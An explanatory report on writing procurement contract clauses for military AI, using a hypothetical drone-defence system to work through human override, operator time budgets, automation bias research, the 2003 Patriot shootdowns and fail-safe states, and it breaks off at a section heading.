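# Contract clauses for military AI: human override, fail-safes, continuity, evidence and audit rights

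## How armed forces buy AI and where contract terms fit

A contract clause for military AI is a term in a purchase agreement that sets out how an AI system must behave, what evidence the supplier must provide, or how the buyer may use the system. Some clauses bind the supplier, for example to give operators a way to stop the system, or to keep logs and make them available for inspection. Others bind the armed force, which may agree not to use a product for certain purposes. Breaching either kind of clause has legal consequences. NATO and governments including the United States and the United Kingdom have also adopted principles on responsible military AI in recent years, but these commit a government without giving it a claim against a company.

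Armed forces buy most of their AI from companies, often as part of another product. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes AI as typically an enabling technology rather than a standalone item. A single weapon system may contain separate AI components for combining sensor data, navigating and predicting when parts will fail. These components may come with a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that several systems share, so the contract that needs a particular safeguard may not be the one for the weapon itself.

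### A drone defence system and its four suppliers

Suppose an air force buys a system to protect a base against small drones. The system watches the sky with radar and cameras, judges whether an object is a drone, a bird or a crewed aircraft, and cues an interceptor, giving it a target and a track to follow. Four companies are involved. An integrator designs the whole system, buys the parts and sells the result. A smaller firm supplies the recognition software. That software contains a base model, a general AI model that a large developer trained on images and text and licenses to many customers. The smaller firm has adapted the model to label objects in the sky and write a short alert for the operator. A cloud company hosts part of the system, including the stored recordings and the heavier analysis, and the rest runs on computers at the air base.

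The air force has a contract only with the integrator. The integrator is the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government and is responsible to it for the whole delivery. The other three companies are subcontractors, which supply the prime contractor or another subcontractor and have no contract with the government for that work. If the developer withdraws its model, or the cloud company starts deleting recordings after a week, the air force will generally have no contractual claim against either. It can seek a remedy from the integrator, but whether the integrator can then seek one from anyone else depends on the terms of its subcontracts.

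Buyers deal with this through flow-down clauses, which oblige the prime contractor to put the same duty into its subcontracts. In the drone system, a duty to keep recordings has to pass from the integrator to the cloud company. A duty to give notice of model changes has to pass through the software firm to the model's developer, which has many other customers and little reason to change its standard terms for one of them. In American defence contracts, a standard clause forbids the contractor to copy federal procurement clauses into subcontracts for commercial products or services unless the rules call for it. The integrator can still negotiate a duty in its own words, but it can't always tell the subcontractor that a regulation requires it. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), an article from the law firm Bradley, warns that most standard templates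 and flow-down clauses leave out AI-specific questions of intellectual property and data rights, such as who owns a model after a subcontractor has adapted it.

### From principle to acceptance test

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. A principle changes its form as it passes through them. Reliability, a staple of government statements on military AI, might go through the drone purchase like this (the figures are invented):

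| Phase | What the air force does | What "reliability" has become |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of operational requirements | Decides that drones threaten the base, and whether it needs AI to meet the threat | A worry: the system might send an interceptor at a crewed aircraft |
| Specification of technical requirements | Writes down what the product must do | A number: at most one false cue per 1,000 passes by crewed aircraft, in stated weather, with or without the cloud link |
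| Exploration of suppliers and call for tenders | Publishes the requirement and the criteria for choosing | A condition of entry, or a way to earn extra marks |
| Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Compares bids, probes the claims, settles the terms | A contract clause: the integrator promises the number and must prove it |
| Contract and delivery management | Tests the delivery, then accepts and pays, or refuses | An acceptance test, which the system must pass before payment |
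| Review | Watches performance in service | Requalification: some or all of the tests again after the system changes |

Most of the difficulty lies in turning a concern into a measurable requirement. Goussac and Boulanin want requirements to be explicit, testable and suitable for a contract before the buyer invites bids, because adding them later is harder. The wording also determines how much testing is needed. Suppose an air force requires that a system give a false cue on fewer than one in 1,000 aircraft passes. If each pass is independent of the others, the system must complete about 3,000 passes without a false cue before the air force can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the requirement. (A system with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 3,000 passes without a false cue.) No air force is going to fly 3,000 aircraft past a base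 for this test, so the contract has to settle how many of the passes may come from recordings or simulation, and who picks them. If a clause says only that the system "shall be reliable", the parties will have to argue about all of this after delivery.

In a tender, the buyer must decide which properties are conditions of entry and which only earn a bidder marks. Anke Allenhöfer, counsel at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that products should be excluded if they fail verifiable criteria for compliance with the law of armed conflict. Explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability would instead earn marks. This gives firms a sensible incentive to invest in them, but a bidder with poor auditability may still win on a low price. The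 buyer then owns a system whose records it can't properly inspect, even if the contract gives it the right to audit them. Properties that later clauses depend on should therefore be conditions of entry.

Allenhöfer is more persuasive on timing. Engineers settle the software architecture, training data and human oversight mechanisms early in development, and changing them later is difficult and expensive. A buyer that first raises human oversight during contract negotiations may find that the product is already finished.

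Traditional procurement developed around large hardware. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter, for example, in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Goussac and Boulanin write that for software-heavy and AI systems, the phases of procurement frequently overlap and repeat. The base model in the drone system may change several times during the contract, so passing the acceptance test in March is weak evidence about the software running in November. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to review whether new weapons are lawful. Allenhöfer argues that if a system changes past a certain threshold, the state has to review it again, and that it needs the manufacturer's cooperation to do so. She would therefore have the supply contract require the manufacturer to take part in repeated reviews, accept change requests and carry out the changes.

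It is hard to say how often governments do any of this. Goussac and Boulanin drew on policy documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop, but still found it difficult to establish how states carry their commitments on responsible AI into their faster buying procedures. For now, the case for procurement as a safeguard rests mostly on what contracts could do. Governments are also under pressure to buy AI quickly. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War directed his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

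### The American buying routes

The scope for special terms depends on the legal route of the purchase. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, set out the American routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* during the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to agree that the department could use its models for any lawful purpose, and commentators were asking whether a company may restrict a government's use of its product at all. Tillipman replies that contractors routinely do so, within limits that depend on the route, the type of contract and the negotiated terms.

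Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal purchases, an agency has the most freedom when it negotiates an ordinary contract under Part 15. The two sides can write tailored terms on usage, data, transparency and governance. Agencies often avoid this route for AI because it is slow and heavy on procedure. The FAR Council (2026), the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, is proposing to rewrite it through twelve separate rules. The law firm Covington, in *Inside Government Contracts*, expects some of the changes to Part 15 to materially affect how agencies run their purchases.

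A commercial purchase under Part 12 is the most common route for federal AI, and it leaves much less room to negotiate. The government buys existing products on roughly standard commercial terms, and the regulation limits its power to demand more than is customary in the market. Negotiation starts from the supplier's standard conditions, including its acceptable use policy. An agency can ask for an audit right or a longer notice period, but the supplier has to agree and will often want something in return. An agency has even less room when it switches on an AI feature inside an existing software licence, because the old agreement covers the feature and changing its terms would mean reopening the whole deal. The same is true when an agency orders from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of master contracts negotiated centrally by the General Services Administration (GSA), because it inherits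 the terms GSA agreed and has limited authority to change them.

An other transaction agreement is a defence agreement made outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), mainly for research, prototypes and some production. The parties negotiate most of its terms. In 2025 the Pentagon used such agreements for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon can use this flexibility to secure broad rights of use, and a company can use it to add restrictions. Choosing this type of agreement does not add safeguards that neither side requested.

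The drone system is an example of an integrator embedding AI in a larger product. The air force may have negotiated its contract with the integrator line by line, while the software firm took the base model on the developer's standard commercial licence. The air force has plenty of room to negotiate special terms with the integrator, but the software firm may have hardly any with the developer, and the air force takes no part in that deal. An integrator that promises things its suppliers have never promised carries the risk itself. A large defence company may be willing to do that for a price, but its promise doesn't oblige the developer to hand over a log.

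Tillipman's larger worry is that public debate has covered only half of the problem. In Washington Technology, she argues that buying on commercial terms also makes it hard for the government to obtain the transparency, audit rights, data protection and safeguards against lock-in that it needs. She reasons from the purchasing rules and doesn't count contracts, so she can't show how often agencies lack these protections. But her argument is consistent with how commercial purchasing works, and it explains why GSA tried to write its own standard AI clause.

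### British conditions and the European exclusion

The UK Ministry of Defence builds its contracts largely from numbered standard conditions called DEFCONs. These cover matters common to many kinds of purchase, such as intellectual property, quality assurance, records and termination. The buyer picks the relevant conditions and adds terms specific to the purchase. If no DEFCON covers an AI-specific duty, such as retesting after a model update, someone has to write it into the specification or add a special term. The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, is an internal policy, so it binds a supplier only as far as the contract incorporates it.

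Teams have less and less time to draft contracts. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a fast track that would let the ministry contract for novel commercial technology, including software, within three months, compared with two years for major platforms. A team with three months will mostly use the wording it already has, so a tested set of AI terms that is ready to use is more useful than a better set that would have to be negotiated from scratch.

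Legislation doesn't meet this need either. The EU AI Act, the most comprehensive AI statute so far, excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law, which governs defence activities, is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Because the exclusion is limited to systems used exclusively for these purposes, it would not cover the integrator's sale of the same drone detector to a civilian airport. A base model on general sale also doesn't become a purely military product because one of its users is an air force. Tall, Mehrens and Evans, of the law firm Faegre Drinker, advise suppliers to make sure that a product falls within the exclusion, since the Act otherwise applies in full.

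### What practitioners recommend

With little statute to lean on, lawyers have drawn up lists of what a defence AI contract should contain. Tall and her colleagues' article is short and fairly typical. It recommends:

- a compliance clause that goes beyond ordinary law to international law, national defence policy and the rules of engagement, with enough flexibility to adapt the system when those rules change
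- human-in-the-loop integration, which allows an operator to override a wrong decision
- critical fail-safes inside the system itself
- a business continuity clause
- evidence of security standards, technical safeguards and disaster recovery plans, which the supplier hands over before the purchase
- documentation of how the system reaches decisions, access to data logs, and clear lines of reporting
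- audit and monitoring that the buyer can trigger regularly, with audit rights passed down the supply chain

This checklist is sound, but it is not yet a set of clauses because almost every item lacks a testable requirement. For a system that cues interceptors, for example, a clause would need to define a critical fail-safe and specify what it should do if the cameras fail when a drone is already inbound. The item on human control also conflates two arrangements. "Human in the loop" usually means human approval, where the system can't act until a person authorises the action. An override is a power to stop, reverse or replace what the system has already decided or begun, and a contract can require either without the other.

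The list is also written from the buyer's perspective. It omits limits that a supplier might place on the customer, which were the subject of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The GSA clause

American defence purchasing had no single comprehensive AI clause as of May 2026, according to the National Law Review article. Contracting officers apply older rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export control and supply chains to AI as best they can, along with some newer rules. For instance, Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 bars contractors and their subcontractors at every tier from using AI on Pentagon contracts if it comes from companies owned, controlled or influenced by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The integrator in the drone example would have to check for such ties at the company that developed the base model as well as the one that sold it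 the software.

The closest thing to a general AI clause is 552.239-7001, from GSA, a civilian agency that buys for much of the federal government. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining the term, permitted only American AI systems, and gave the government a licence to use the product for any lawful government purpose. It also overrode the supplier's own terms wherever the two conflicted. Industry objected strongly to the draft.

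GSA published a revised draft on 17 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft applied only where a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would process government data. It exempted models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and models whose function was incidental to the purchase. It narrowed the licence to the purposes and scope of the particular contract or order. It also replaced the ban on foreign models with a duty to maximise the use of US-controlled ones, and gave suppliers an express right to withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) suggests that the draft might still be broad, because "government data" included everything that went into or came out of the model,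 and GSA had not defined "processed by" or "incidental".

GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own acquisition regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion, and that the formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, had no date yet. GSA planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

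The final text is narrower than the June draft in some respects. It does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems, and Will notes that duties now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, whereas the June draft assigned them by role. It is wider in that it expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain a language model, many of which the June draft would have exempted. It still takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, which partly answers Tillipman's worry. A single agency that clicks through a commercial licence has little bargaining power, but GSA buys for so many agencies that it can add its own conditions.

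Whether the clause reaches the armed forces depends on whose contract they use. Venable described the June version as applying to GSA's own solicitations and contracts, including Schedule contracts and others open to the whole government. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity with authority to buy through GSA, which includes the armed forces. If the final text works the same way, an air force that orders an AI writing assistant from the Schedule gets the clause. Contracts that the Pentagon awards under its own rules, and other transaction agreements, include the clause only if someone adds it.

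The GSA text would almost certainly not cover the drone system. Armed forces don't order interceptors from GSA's catalogue, and even on a GSA contract the parties would dispute whether the language model was a "material feature" of a product that mainly processes radar tracks and camera images. The air force's lawyers can, and in places should, borrow from the GSA text. But they and the integrator will have to write their own terms for the parts of the system that could hurt somebody.

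## Requiring a human override

In a weapons contract, "human control" may refer to different arrangements. Under human approval, the system waits for a person to authorise it before acting. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Supervision therefore requires an override, but a system that needs approval may not have one. For example, an operator who presses "engage" may have no way to call the interceptor back after launch.

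In the drone defence system, approval and supervision differ most when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a frozen screen. A system that needs approval won't launch an interceptor, so the drone may reach the base, while a system that is only supervised will launch one even if the software has mistaken a helicopter for a drone. A wrong launch is a greater danger at a base that shares its airspace with civilian traffic than at a remote base attacked by drones every night, so an air force might reasonably want both modes. The contract then has to specify who may switch between them and how the console shows which one is on.

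### Judgment and control in government policy

The phrases that governments use for human control don't specify any one of these arrangements. The British campaign group Article 36 put forward "meaningful human control" in 2013, but states have never agreed on what makes control meaningful. The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but its glossary doesn't define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who decides when and where to switch on an autonomous weapon may already have exercised enough judgment.

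The 2023 text replaced a directive that Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The policy had no fixed revision cycle before then, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether the short deadline allowed enough analysis. The 2023 version was still in force in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone drafting a contract now should check for a newer text before citing the 2023 version. If a contract incorporates "Directive 3000.09"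 without a date, its meaning could change every year. The contract should give the date of the version it relies on or, better, write out the requirement in full.

The 2023 directive applies to organisations within the Pentagon, not to contractors. It makes the heads of the military departments and agencies responsible for designing weapons to allow human judgment. An integrator that delivers a drone defence system without an override has not breached the directive, though the air force might breach it by fielding the system. If the air force wants a claim against the integrator, the contract has to provide one.

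Parts of the directive are worth copying into that contract. Its interface rules require that trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Its ethical principles include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. It also has rules on ending engagements, which belong with fail-safes. But the directive sets no time limit for an override and does not require human approval for each shot.

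The directive's weapon categories are more precise for a drafter than its general standard. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to human approval. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but the operator can step in before damage becomes unacceptable, which is human supervision. The wider category of autonomous weapons can include ones that nobody can override after activation. Just Security complains that people routinely conflate these terms. In a contract, that confusion could be expensive because the integrator would build one kind of weapon and the air force would expect another.

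The categories also determine who checks the weapon. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The drone system would be exempt in either mode. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that these target equipment rather than people. The buyer therefore loses a check, because the senior officials verify before fielding that the interface and training allow operators to exercise judgment. The air force must still test the system and train its operators, but for a base-defence system no panel above it has to confirm the result. An acceptance test in the contract can fill some of that gap.

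The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) uses the campaigners' phrase, aiming for reliable systems under "meaningful human control exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". Because that involvement may vary with the context, this is closer to the American standard than it sounds. JSP 936 is more demanding on procedure. For every agreed context of use, a project must set out where people are involved and who is responsible, and review this when the context changes. It must analyse which functions go to people and which to the AI, so that people remain in control of the system's effects. It must also write human-factors requirements, which concern how people use the system, with acceptance criteria for each. This at least obliges officials to set a test that a supplier can pass or fail, although JSP 936 leaves them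 to work out what the test should be.

### The oversight paragraph in the GSA draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to put human oversight into a standard contract term. Paragraph (e)(3) of GSA's March 2026 draft would have required the contractor to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". At a minimum, the system would have had to summarise its intermediate actions and decision points, explain why it routed a request to a particular model, and identify how it retrieved its data, with links and excerpts from the sources. These minimum requirements cover only traceability, and none of them would let a person stop the system.

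The draft paragraph requires "a means" but does not specify how quickly it must work or what result it must produce. Suppose three companies bid to supply the drone system under this wording. One offers a log that officers can read the next morning, another offers a telephone line to a help desk that can suspend the service, and the third offers a console switch that blocks a launch within half a second. A tester would have no grounds for failing the log or the help desk. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*, a law firm's summary of the draft, repeats the duty almost word for word.

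An air force placing an order under the draft could not easily have fixed this in the clause itself. The draft let the parties to an individual order revise several paragraphs by agreement, including those on intellectual property and changes to the model, but not paragraph (e). The air force would have had to put the details in the technical specification.

Part of (e)(3) survived into the June draft. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, objected in August that most contractors only integrate or use language models and generally cannot compel the "intermediate-step disclosure" that the revised clause required. GSA therefore kept the demand for traceability, but the objection does not show whether it kept the wording on oversight and intervention. The new title suggests a change of emphasis. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised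 Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a clause on safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" became one on safeguarding data within language models. A buyer who needs a stop control should write one into the contract regardless, because even the March wording would not have secured it.

### How long the operator has

The time an operator has to decide depends on the speed of the target and the range of the sensors, so the buyer can work it out before inviting bids. Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres per second, the radar detects it at 2,000 metres, and the defenders must stop it before it comes within 400 metres of the base. The drone covers those 1,600 metres in 40 seconds. The software takes 5 seconds to classify it and the interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach it. That leaves the operator 20 seconds, during which the drone flies from 1,800 metres away to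 1,000.

Any delay in the display or the launch command reduces those 20 seconds, as does a faster drone. If the drone flies at 60 metres per second and everything else stays the same, the operator has less than 7 seconds. At 80 metres per second, there is no time for a human decision. If a clause requires human approval without stating the drone speed and detection range it assumes, the enemy can therefore make that approval impossible by buying a faster drone.

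The number of drones matters as much as their speed. If ten arrive together, one operator has 2 seconds for each. If a careful decision takes 6 seconds, one operator can handle three drones in the time available, so the air force would need four operators for ten. Alternatively, it could keep one operator and buy a better radar. Ten decisions would take that operator 60 seconds, and classification and flight would bring the total to 80, so the radar would have to detect the drones at 3,600 metres. The air force can price both options before it signs a contract.

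Letting the operator approve several targets together takes less time than approving each one separately, and the operator gets the full 20 seconds for a single decision. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets. Approving the ten tracks now on the screen would count as selection by an operator, but approving "all small drones tonight" would not. If one of the ten tracks is a rescue helicopter, however, the operator has to spot it among nine real drones. The contract should therefore require the screen to mark any track that differs from the rest and let the operator remove it from the group.

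After a switch to human supervision, the operator still has only 2 seconds per drone to notice a mistake, and any mistake they miss now leads to a launch. There may be good military reasons to accept this risk during a mass attack, but the air force should accept it knowingly, and the contract should prevent the system from changing modes by itself when the screen fills up.

### A requirement that a product can fail

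With these figures, the air force can replace "a means for oversight" with a testable requirement. The table shows one example for the drone system, with invented thresholds.

| Question | Requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override? | The duty operator or the shift supervisor, each acting alone | Each stops a simulated launch without the other's consent |
| Which actions? | A pending launch, an interceptor in flight, and the label on a track | Testers override all three, in both approval and supervision modes |
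| How quickly? | The system blocks a pending launch within 0.5 seconds of the command | 300 commands in a row succeed with ten tracks on the screen |
| With what information? | For each track: label, confidence, distance, any transponder reply and seconds left; for the whole system: the current mode | Air force operators read these correctly, under time pressure, in a trial |
| Over what link? | A wire from console to launcher and a radio link to the interceptor, neither passing through the cloud | Testers repeat the other tests with the cloud connection cut |
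| What happens to an action already begun? | The interceptor accepts an abort until 2 seconds before impact, and the console shows when it is too late | Testers send aborts at set points in real and simulated flights |

Testing the override's speed takes little effort. If the override works 300 times in a row under conditions like those in service, the air force can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. A team could press a button 300 times in an afternoon. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials, as with the aircraft passes, but here a machine can press the button.

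The abort is harder to specify. Suppose an interceptor flies for 15 seconds. A late transponder reply may show 8 seconds into the flight that the target is a crewed aircraft, and the operator may take another 3 seconds to react. An abort that works until 2 seconds before impact leaves 2 seconds to spare. One that works only for the first 10 seconds would be too late, though the supplier could truthfully advertise it as an in-flight abort. The requirement should also define a successful abort, including where the interceptor may come down. Otherwise, the supplier's engineers will make that choice.

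Strict limits on who may use the override can also delay its use. The air force will want some protection on the override, because an enemy who could send false stop commands would be able to disarm the base. But a password at the moment of use might take 5 of the operator's 20 seconds, and requiring two people to agree might take all 20. It makes more sense to check identities at the start of the shift and keep the button simple.

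### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The screen and the button are useful only if the operator notices that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's output, or to stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s, mostly in flight simulators.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simple simulated flying task that required responding to events on a set of gauges. The gauges were always accurate, and the researchers had told the students so. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action,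 students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

Findings about students may not apply to air defence operators, but professionals also seem to trust automation too much. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported a simulator study of 25 airline pilots. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed it running normally. Pilots who felt more personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other sources.

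An operator's other duties may matter more than experience. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out three simulated cockpit tasks at once, including monitoring an automated system that sometimes failed. People caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when it varied. In a separate experiment, people who only had to monitor the automation did well whether its reliability was constant or varied. An air force that also has its drone operator handle the radio and the visitor log is likely to lose some of the protection it paid for. Buyers naturally want a system that performs consistently, but that consistency seems to make people less vigilant.

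Research on military tasks is more recent. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This gives some support for training, but suggests that a half-day familiarisation course may lead to over-reliance. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, under no threat of attack.

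None of these studies gives a figure that an air force could put in a contract, but they show that it would be wrong to assume the operator catches every error. Suppose the software wrongly cues an interceptor at one in 1,000 passing aircraft, and operators accept 65 per cent of the wrong cues, as the students did. The system would then launch at about one passing aircraft in 1,500. The human check would prevent only about a third of the wrong launches, and the air force might do better to spend its money on improving the software.

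### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to the battery's signals, and the battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so its crew had poor information about the surrounding airspace. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, three times as long as the operator in the drone example. The army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight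 path changed.

Human approval was in place that night, in that the crew could have held their fire, but they lacked independent information and a habit of doubting the machine. Besides the software's own label and confidence, the drone system's screen should therefore show something the operator can check the label against, such as a transponder reply or a camera image. Under UK Ministry of Defence policy, projects whose AI advises an operator should similarly identify alternative sources of information and where they come from.

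On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. By then commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby to prevent further accidents. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the computer was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Keeping the launchers on standby would have prevented the launch, but the crew accidentally removed that safeguard because they had lost track of the mode. This is why the table above includes an on-screen display of the current mode. A good acceptance test would also repeat this sequence by putting the system in supervision mode with the launchers on standby, bringing them to ready, and checking that the console gives a warning before anything can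 fire.

### Can a contract supply a competent operator?

Someone sceptical of override clauses could say the Patriot cases prove that a contract can supply an override control but not an operator who is able to use it. The supplier doesn't recruit the operators or set their shifts, and it won't be present when a tired operator has 20 seconds to decide. On this view, the clause mostly gives the armed force evidence of human control to present to a parliamentary committee.

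Buyers can specify more than the hardware. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and concluded in 2005 that operators needed more involvement and control, and that this would require changes to the software, displays and training, all of which an armed force can buy.

Staffing is the most awkward item because the air force supplies the operators. The integrator can still promise a workload, for example that one trained operator can handle three tracks in 20 seconds with a stated error rate. If the air force then assigns one person to ten tracks, it is using the product outside the limits recorded in the contract. The integrator has good reason to agree to this clause, because it protects the integrator. An officer who asks for four operators can also cite it to one who wants to pay for only one. JSP 936 recommends this kind of planning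 but does not require it: projects "should" identify the numbers and locations of the personnel they need.

Directive 3000.09 requires the military departments to certify that operators have learned a system's capabilities well enough to exercise judgment. The departments can't do this properly without the supplier's knowledge of how the system goes wrong. The contract should therefore require a simulator that reproduces the errors found in testing, such as a helicopter that the software labels as a drone at dusk. JSP 936 calls it essential for training to cover edge cases, including ones that force a team back to older ways of working. But when the ministry published it, there were no set competency profiles for AI roles, so a British contract would have to describe what the operator must be able to do instead of citing a recognised qualification.

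Interface trials come closest to testing the operator and the override control together. The air force would choose 20 of its own operators, rather than the integrator's staff, to review recorded and simulated tracks in which the software makes planted mistakes. The contract would set a minimum share of mistakes that they must catch in the time available. How often the mistakes appear will affect the result. If one track in 30 is wrong, operators soon learn to be suspicious. In service the rate might be nearer one in 1,000, and people are worse at spotting rare errors. At 6 seconds per track, a trial with 60 planted errors at that rate would take 100 hours, or 5 hours for each operator. That is tedious but feasible, and the trial needs to measure how the tedium affects operators.

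Even so, operators in a trial know that someone is watching them. Airport security partly solves this problem with X-ray machines that can insert images of weapons into scans of real passengers' bags, which keeps screeners alert and records how many they miss. The drone system could similarly insert false tracks during quiet shifts, as long as the contract required a physical block on the launchers during these tests. The air force would then have evidence of how its operators perform in normal working conditions, including overnight.

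The trial also needs repeating when the software changes. An update that makes the recognition model more accurate could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, because mistakes would be rarer and operators would trust the model more. JSP 936 requires projects to involve users in testing software updates and retrained AI systems. If the contract's requalification tests cover only the model's accuracy, the integrator could pass them even if operators have become worse at overriding the system.

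## Requiring fail-safes

An override works only if somebody uses it, whereas a fail-safe automatically takes the system to a safe state after a fault. The drone defence system should have both, because a fault may also take away the operator's controls, for instance by freezing the console or cutting the cable to the launcher. They also need different tests, because an operator can test an override by pressing a button, but testing a fail-safe means causing a fault and leaving the console alone.

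American legislators have used the term more loosely. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when an autonomous weapon is degraded, jammed or spoofed (fed false signals). The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and where it suits the system's design. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar requirement into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a drafter should check what the final act kept. Manual control also achieves nothing if the person taking over is distracted or has only 2 seconds left to act.

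### Choosing the safe state

The safe state is the condition, defined in advance for each mission, that does the least harm when nobody can rely on the system. For a weapon that searches an area for targets, the safe state is usually off, because software that can no longer tell a tank from a tractor should not be choosing what to attack. Switching off a system that defends a base, however, may expose everyone there to drone attacks.

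The safest response to a failure can even change within a day. Blocking every launch is the safer course in the afternoon, when civilian aircraft are on approach and no attack is expected, but it may be the most dangerous thing the system could do at night, when the airspace is closed and drones are inbound. The contract therefore needs at least two safe states and a rule on who chooses between them at the start of a shift. In the drone system, a "launch block" could lock the launchers while the sensors and alarms keep running. A "reduced defence" could drop the AI's labels, sort tracks by simple rules on speed, size and height, and require human approval for every launch.

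Stopping is the easiest fail-safe response to test, but reduced defence will often be more useful. The air force should know the limits of reduced defence before it signs the contract. One operator has time to approve launches against only about three drones, so a reduced defence with one operator would probably fail against ten.

Handing control to a person is less cautious than it looks, because it tends to happen at the worst moment. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and left two pilots to fly the aircraft by hand. It was still flyable, but they stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. A handover needs a person who is already following events and has enough time to act. A contract that allows handovers should also specify what the system does when nobody responds.

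If the trouble began with an update, the system can return to an earlier software version. Reloading and restarting takes longer than the other responses, perhaps several minutes, and a drone could arrive well before then, so the system needs another safe state in the meantime. The older version may also fail to recognise a type of drone that appeared last month. The integrator should keep the last accepted version at the base and prove that it loads without a cloud connection.

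### Limits of time and area in Directive 3000.09

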